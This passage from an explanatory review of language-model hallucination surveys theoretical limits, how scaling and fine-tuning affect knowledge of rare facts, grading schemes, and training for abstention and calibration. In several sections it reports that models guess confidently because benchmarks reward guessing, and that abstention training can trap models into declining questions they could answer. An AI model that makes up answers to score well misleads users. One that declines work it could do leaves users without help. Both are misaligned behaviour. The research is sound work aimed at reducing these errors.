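A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards, and the adversary has revealed the numbers from −5 to 100. An algorithm that continues with 101, 102 and so on will always be right. But it also has to decide whether −6 belongs to the language. Producing −6 is an error if the language starts at −5, while never producing it misses a valid number if the language contains all the integers. The adversary can then reveal −6, and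 the algorithm faces the same problem with −7.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict is very common. They call an algorithm consistent if, with enough examples, it produces only valid new strings. It has breadth if it can produce every valid string it has not seen. A model that only writes "I am a language model" makes no errors but has almost no breadth. For most interesting collections of languages, no algorithm that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can have both consistency and breadth.

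This result assumes that the algorithm sees only valid examples. If it also sees invalid strings, labelled as invalid, it can achieve both goals for any list of languages. In the example with whole numbers, labelling −6 as invalid would show at once that the language starts at −5. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could work this way, because it marks which of a model's outputs are bad.

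Full breadth is also more than most people need. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) order the valid strings, for example by importance, and measure the share an algorithm eventually produces. They found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still produces a positive share of the valid strings. They later raised the guaranteed share to one half, which is the best possible because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

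An average of this kind can hide large gaps. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) arrange strings so that similar ones are close together and prove that, for some collections of languages, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. For a language model, this would be like covering most subjects well but producing almost nothing about one of them.

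Other results suggest that tolerating occasional errors can help. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that an algorithm gets credit for a string only if it produces it early enough, with earlier deadlines for more plausible strings. For some collections of languages, no algorithm that eventually stops making errors can guarantee producing any positive share of the language on time, however generous the deadlines. An algorithm that keeps making errors, but ever more rarely, can guarantee half of the language if the deadlines grow fast enough.

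That result covers collections of languages that can be listed, even if the list is endless. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study collections too large to list. For some of these, an algorithm can make errors vanishingly rare but cannot eliminate them. For others, the error rate cannot fall below a fixed level, which can be anything up to 100%. Nobody has shown that human knowledge resembles these extreme collections, so we can infer little from them about the error rates of real models.

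The results on breadth show that a model that learns only from valid examples cannot both avoid all errors and produce the full range of valid statements. A model that abstains can still avoid errors, because it already gives up part of that range. For languages from a list, an error rate too low to matter also remains possible. A model can reach a low rate without losing useful answers only if nobody needs the strings it gives up. However, these guarantees only describe what happens eventually, and the algorithm can never determine whether it has made its last error.

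### The open-world argument

In all these theorems, the set of correct answers stays the same while the model learns. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) thinks this is unrealistic because an intelligent system has to deal with an unlimited range of tasks and situations, and nothing guarantees that what it learned in the past will hold in the future. In a well-known example adapted from Bertrand Russell's about a chicken, a turkey is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer kills it. People face the same difficulty, as David Hume pointed out in the 18th century.

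Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data. Developers can in principle correct this, because the training data are finite. In false generalisation, the model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Bowen Xu argues that this is inevitable, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other unless we assume something about the cases it will face.

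Abstention does not fully solve the problem. If we tell a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, we want it to work out 1 × 2, even though the answer is not in its records. A system that declined every new question would be little more than a database. A second model that checked the first one's answers could also make mistakes, because it would have to judge cases it had not seen.

This is a good reason to doubt any promise that a model will never be wrong. It also applies to confidence thresholds. A model learns from past cases how far to trust its own answers, and it can be wrong even when those cases strongly support its confidence, as the turkey was on its last morning, when it had the most evidence for its belief.

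But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that errors must be common, and a model may never make one on a particular question. For example, the symbol for gold is unlikely to change, and the rules of addition will not. Bowen Xu agrees that more data can greatly reduce hallucination when future questions resemble past ones. The open-world argument therefore rules out a guarantee of no wrong answers for any model that generalises, even one that abstains when unsure. It does not rule out an error rate too low to matter, or a low rate achieved without losing useful answers. Experiments are needed to find out how close a model can come to either.

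## Does training on more facts remove the errors?

The most direct way to reduce errors is to teach a model more facts. Developers can do this in pretraining, with more text and a larger network, or later, by fine-tuning the model on facts it lacks. More pretraining reduces errors, but the amount of text and the network size needed rise steeply for rare facts. Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

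### How often a fact has to appear

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in its network), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough because only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand were relevant to the question.

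People who were given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents and hardly at all on those that had lost few, which suggests that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy rather than merely correlating with it.

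Collecting more text of the same kind would not help much. The researchers compared five datasets that different groups had assembled and found that facts common in one were nearly always common in the others. A new crawl of the web would therefore mostly repeat facts that models have already learned.

Larger models were more accurate on rare facts, gaining a roughly constant number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy. They give a quadrillion parameters in one part of the paper and more than a quintillion in another. Even the lower figure is over 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so neither is a reliable forecast.

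### How much a model can store

A model's size also limits how much it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A birthday, as one date out of 365, takes about 8.5 bits, so it would need a little more than four parameters, not counting the name that goes with it.

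A model trained on the web has to store far more than an encyclopedia. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that the total amount a model memorises levels off once the model is full. If developers then double the amount of text, the model retains about half as much of each item. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites evidence that a model short of space tends to retain frequent facts over rare ones, and that removing some of the training data can help it use the space better. Adding training text can therefore make a full model lose some facts it would otherwise have kept.

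Memorising also takes repetition. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

### What the rarest facts cost

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a curve that lets us quantify this. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated service to check whether the works existed. Each reference's score combined its relevance to the topic with how well its details matched a real publication.

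The smallest models mostly produced imitations of references. Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, eight of them to the same book with different publication years. Larger models recalled real works, including less famous ones. Among the works that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

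For 16 of the models, the researchers fitted this formula:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The topics included climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The curve gives these scores:

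| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, so the curve predicted too high a score on the rare topic.

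To score 0.90 on the rare topic as well, a model needs the expression in brackets to equal 2.20. With S at 32, the middle term contributes only 0.69, so 1.48 log₁₀ P must be 6.70. That makes P about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion parameters, which is 21 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Smith and colleagues give about 50 trillion, which is higher than their published coefficients imply. Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 would take a model roughly 40 times larger again.

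If we instead kept the model at 1.6 trillion parameters and added text, S would have to rise from 32 to about 560,000. That is nearly 18,000 times as many works, so the topic would no longer be rare.

These figures are rough estimates, because size and topic together explain only about 60% of the variation in scores, nobody outside the companies could count how often a topic appeared in the training text, and the calculation extends well beyond the models that the researchers used to fit the curve. But the general pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. As models grow, they soon run out of errors to fix on common topics, and each further gain on rare topics takes a larger increase in size.

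Li found a similar pattern with very different questions. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and the hardest include when little-known institutions were founded and what little-known computer scientists worked on. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. The gain was 30 points on the middle tier but only two on the most obscure. The test's design accounts for part of the effect of size, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

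Li's comparison over time is more informative. New models often match older ones several times their size on reasoning tests, but on these factual questions, models released between 2023 and 2026 showed no clear improvement at a given size. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. If an institution could have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the year takes about nine bits, however well the model reasons. The trend may also be flat because Li gives no credit for declining to answer. If newer models decline more often, they may have learned more facts than their scores show.

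### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that a model has never stored from those it has stored but cannot retrieve.

To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. If most of its attempts at either task were right, they counted the fact as stored. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to answer all four reliably.

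The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. So most of their remaining errors on this test were about facts they had stored.

The test may exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, because it counted a fact as stored if the model passed one of two tasks, but as recallable only if the model passed all four. The gap between popular and obscure facts is harder to explain this way, since the same tests were used for both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the obscure ones.

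Larger size mainly helped models store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor otherwise answerable fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. But recall failures became more common, because the larger model had stored many facts that it could not reliably retrieve.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at where in an answer models go wrong. They took questions that 16 open models had answered incorrectly, supplied the first token of the right answer, and let the models continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, so it did not shrink as the models grew.

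A model might also use the first token as a hint to guess the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct ones with more confidence, which suggests that they had some knowledge of the answer. This does not give developers a remedy, because someone has to know the answer to supply its first token. When the researchers searched for the right first token without knowing the answer, accuracy barely improved.

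Developers can reduce errors by having models reason before answering. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly. In Li's results, reasoning helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the most obscure, presumably because the models had never stored those answers.

This also explains how models can store nearly all the facts tested in one study, while storage is a severe limit in another. Wikipedia is a standard part of training text, so even its least visited pages are better covered than most of what people write. Developers can remove many errors about facts like these without teaching the model anything new, but for much rarer facts they need a larger model or more text about the subject.

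### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on written statements of the facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more, even though this looks like a cheaper way to fill the gaps in its knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provided the first clear evidence of this effect.

The researchers first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question several times, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt. They labelled a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model was always right and "Unknown" if it was never right, with two grades in between. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions without any documents, varying the share of Unknown examples while keeping other conditions the same.

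The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to other questions it could answer before. The larger the share of Unknown examples, the worse this became.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on known facts left out of the training. Accuracy on these first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

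According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), other researchers have found the same effect in long answers and in the general instruction data that developers use to build chatbots.

### Why new facts do harm

One explanation is that the model learns to make up answers. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, give the example of training a model to answer "1987" when asked when John Estes was born. If the model has never come across John Estes, the example teaches it to produce a plausible year rather than to use facts it has already learned.

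Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts about places. Some places had names that sounded like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

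If the model had run out of space, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. The same would be true if it had picked up a habit of guessing, since it knew nothing about either kind of place. This is good evidence that the new facts interfered with similar old ones. But the test covered only facts the model had known beforehand, so it did not measure whether the same training also made the model more likely to guess about things it had never known, as the John Estes example suggests it would.

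Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied which mixtures of facts do the most harm. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a model about 2,000 of them through extra pretraining and left the other 1,000 unknown to it. They kept half of the known people for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact, using known people for three types and unknown people for the fourth.

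Accuracy on the fourth type fell by more than half in most cases:

| Type with only unknown people | Accuracy on that type, all training facts known | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 55% | 25% |
| Death year | 65% | 32% |
| Subject of study | 52% | 24% |
| University | 44% | 18% |

The test questions covered people the model had already learned about, so it had lost access to answers it once had. Accuracy on the other three types fell by at most about three points.

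The researchers next replaced only part of one type with unknown people, starting at 5%. When they kept the remaining known examples of that type, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown examples dominated. When they removed those known examples, accuracy fell steeply, even though the training set contained no more new facts. A few new facts can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if the training set has no known examples of the same type, so the overall share of new facts is a poor guide to the risk.

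Dang and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some words in its input more weight than others. To answer "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", the model needs to rely on the name. After training on unknown people, it gave less weight to the name and more to the surrounding words, which are the same for everybody. Its answer was then more likely to be a plausible subject than the right one. *PRISM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training on poorly stored facts similarly led models to give generic answers.

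To check whether attention was a cause, the researchers added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs. Models trained this way lost much less accuracy on the affected type. The harm also spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when their meanings differed.

However, the damage may not begin in the weights that control attention. When Kaplan and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, the model forgot just as much. Attention can still shift when its weights are frozen, because the feed-forward layers change its inputs. In both studies, the harm was greatest for questions that resembled the new material.

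### Ways to reduce the harm

If exposure to unknown people weakens attention to names, training on known people should restore it. Dang and colleagues tested this with a method called KnownPatch. They trained a model on unknown facts of all four types and then finished with known facts, which made up 20% of the training examples. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in random order gave worse results. The method also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final batch, which suggests that it did more than remind the model of particular answers.

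Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model for moving too far from the copy's predictions as it learned new facts. It learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, but its score on old facts fell by only about two points instead of 15. If a model does not need the new facts, a simpler option is to train only its attention layers. When the researchers did this, the model learned the question format, picked up almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones.

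Liu and colleagues designed their method, Prereq-Tune, to keep the learning of facts apart from the learning of a skill. It uses two small sets of extra weights that can be added to a model or removed from it:

1. Train the first set on the facts that the examples require, such as John Estes's year of birth.
2. Freeze the first set and train the second on the task itself, such as answering questions or writing biographies. The model now has the facts it needs, so it has no reason to learn to invent them.
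3. Remove the first set. The model keeps the skill and applies it to what it learned in pretraining.

This works even when the facts are made up. The researchers made several versions of the first set, each with different facts about the same invented person. They used the second set to train the model to give the answer that matched the version it had seen, so it had to learn to answer from what it had stored.

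The researchers tested Prereq-Tune on Llama 3 8B. In the model's biographies of real people, 33% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 45% after Prereq-Tune. The Prereq-Tune biographies were also shorter, averaging 16 claims instead of 21, but they were still more accurate when the researchers compared biographies of similar length. Training on the fictitious biographies without the method's first step resulted in only 15% of claims being correct.

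Accuracy on short questions about real entities rose only from 46.4% to 47.9%. A small gain is expected because Prereq-Tune teaches a model to rely on the knowledge it has and does not add real knowledge. More than half the claims in the biographies were still false, and Liu and colleagues say that the method does not eliminate hallucination.

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, though Dang and colleagues confirmed their main result on one with 32 billion. The experiments suggest that developers can teach a model new facts without making it forget many old ones if they do it carefully, but this does not reduce the number of very rare facts there are to learn.

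### Facts that the training text cannot supply

Even a model that stored and recalled everything in its training text would make some errors, because the world changes after developers collect the text. If a finance minister resigns the day after collection, the text may include thousands of documents that name the old minister and none that name the new one, so the model will very confidently give the old name. Training on more text from before the resignation would only reinforce the error.

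Developers can train the model again on recent text, which shortens the delay but does not remove it. This updating can also make the model forget facts it already holds. Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting when new facts closely resembled many existing ones, as a fact about the new minister would. None of the studies above measured how well models keep up with such changes, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change.

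Other facts are not in any training text, such as what two people said in a private conversation or the birthday of someone who appears in no public record. Training on more text cannot teach a model these facts if nobody has written them down or released them.

A larger model has no better basis for guessing such facts, as with the unseen birthdays behind the singleton bound. Unless it can get the answer from another source, it can avoid an error only by declining to answer.

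## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Developers could easily teach a model to abstain by rewarding it for replying "I don't know" to everything. It is harder to teach it to abstain when it would be wrong and answer when it would be right. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage any abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks used to test models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A model that has never seen someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a question graded this way, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

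They also examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, on subjects including science, mathematics and programming. Nine of them grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, a model may score higher by making something up than by saying it does not know.

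Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Error rate | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge. Guessing also raised its error rate to 76.7%, so abstaining had prevented almost ten wrong answers for every right answer it gave up.

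Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, and buyers use them to choose models. A developer who reduces guessing may therefore be at a disadvantage if this lowers the model's scores. Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of reducing guessing on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4.

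The survey shows that developers have an incentive to tolerate guessing, but it does not measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can accept a lower score despite that incentive.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scores. The benchmark would set a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

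p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right therefore gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 67% likely to be right.

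School exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and some hallucination tests already do so. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the question. One model can then do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. Without a stated penalty, a model that answers readily and one that often declines may suit different uses, and no ranking can be fair to both.

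The four models from 2025 abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty did remove the conflict over accuracy, because answering twice now improved every model's score. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

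Chatbot users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would still have to judge for itself how harmful an error would be in an ordinary conversation.

### How many errors a threshold leaves

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some answers above its confidence threshold wrong, up to 10% of them if the threshold is 90%. Suppose such a model is asked 1,000 questions and is 99.5% confident of its answers to 400 of them, 95% on 200, 80% on another 200 and 30% on the last 200.

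| Answers only above | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 808 | 192 | 0 |
| 50% | 748 | 52 | 200 |
| 90% | 588 | 12 | 400 |
| 99% | 398 | 2 | 600 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 40 wrong answers but loses 160 right ones, or four for each error. Raising it again to 99% prevents only ten more errors and loses 190 right answers, or 19 for each error. In general, withholding answers that have a chance p of being right loses p/(1 − p) right answers for each error prevented. This is the same formula as the penalty, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so preventing the last errors loses the most right answers per error.

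A real model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. If a model is 99.9% confident in a popular misconception, requiring 99% confidence before it answers will not stop it from repeating the misconception. Developers can correct for general overconfidence by treating 99% confidence as 80% if answers at that level are right only 80% of the time. But this correction changes every answer at that level equally, so it cannot separate misconceptions from truths. Training has to make the model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and then get the model to use that confidence to decide whether to answer.

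### Training a model to abstain

The most direct approach is supervised fine-tuning. In one method, R-Tuning, developers find questions that a model cannot answer and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a version of this method with reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 responses to each question and counted it as unknown if none was correct.

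In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The usual reward only separates correct responses from all others, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the algorithm makes neither more likely. But a right answer in the group raises the average, so the algorithm makes abstention less likely, and over time the model stops abstaining.

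Wei and colleagues instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. They trained small models on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of questions. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, without access to documents:

| Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
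|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with a penalty for errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The new reward cut the error rate by more than half and lowered accuracy by only about one point. The loss in accuracy is larger compared with the right-or-wrong reward, which raised accuracy to 36.7%. With the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, the error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%. These results are good evidence that training can turn many wrong answers into abstentions, though these small models still gave roughly two wrong answers for every three right ones.

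Developers can make a model more or less willing to answer by changing the reward for abstaining. In a version of the experiment where Llama 3.1 8B also received documents, Wei and colleagues raised this reward from 0 to 0.5, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. The error rate fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

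Training of this kind can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in these groups, so the model starts to abstain even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all score the same, and the algorithm can no longer learn from comparing them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that can search, tries to prevent this by lowering the reward for abstaining on questions where the model is more likely to succeed.

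A model can also get stuck answering every question. A penalty for wrong answers then cannot teach it to abstain, because the group of sampled responses contains no abstention to compare with them. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one possible reason why their reinforcement learning gave uneven results.

They compared two approaches with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose between answering and abstaining. In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, called a selector, to judge its answers. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate of the chance that it was right exceeded the threshold.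 For a simpler filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and used its confidence in "True", after correcting for overconfidence.

The test used 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
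| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Original model's confidence as a filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The other three methods prevented most of the errors that occurred when the model was simply told the threshold, and the selector kept more right answers than the other two. At the 85% threshold, the simple filter let through only two answers in 2,000 questions. The selector let through about a fifth of the answers, of which 11.3% were wrong. So right answers could be separated from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence suggested. But accuracy fell from 45.3% to 26.4%, so the selector still withheld or lost a large share of the answers the original model got right.

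The reinforcement-learning results are weaker evidence because each run used only 504 questions and the differences between the four versions changed direction between runs. In earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues, models trained with a penalty for errors outscored models trained with a right-or-wrong reward in all six comparisons when the score included the penalty.

### Training a model to state its confidence

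Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, developers can teach it to report how likely it is to be right and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer followed by a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward was:

- for a right answer, 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer, −q²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence is also p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

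Not every penalty for poor calibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer nears 100%, a model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. After ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward, the gap was 37 percentage points. With the new reward, it was three points, and accuracy was almost the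 same (62.1% instead of 63.0%).

This training does not prevent errors by itself, because the model still answered every question and 38% of its answers were wrong. But it helps the user decide which answers to trust.

### Does training for reasoning reduce abstention?

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which should encourage guessing if the argument about grading is right. The results mostly support this. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 14.8% of questions before it was trained with a right-or-wrong reward, and on none afterwards. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

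Their own calibration results agree, though the effect was modest. On subjects that the training had not covered, ordinary reasoning training on HotpotQA raised the base model's calibration error from 40 points to 46, and the same kind of training on mathematics raised it from 45 to 49.

The reward seems to matter more than the reasoning. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on new subjects fell from 46 to 39 points. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 26 points without this reasoning and 21 points with it. Reasoning models can abstain often, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, but developers who reward only correct answers should expect less abstention.

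### What happens inside the model

A model may answer a question even when its internal calculations contain signs that it should not. Researchers have traced some hallucinations to parts of the network that recognise familiar names and sometimes activate wrongly. For example, such a part might activate in response to a well-known scientist's name, and the model might then name a paper that the scientist never wrote.

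In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a model answers a question. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference meant the model was about to answer. This correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

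The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models detected that information was missing. But on average the difference was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, and the models were about to answer those questions anyway.

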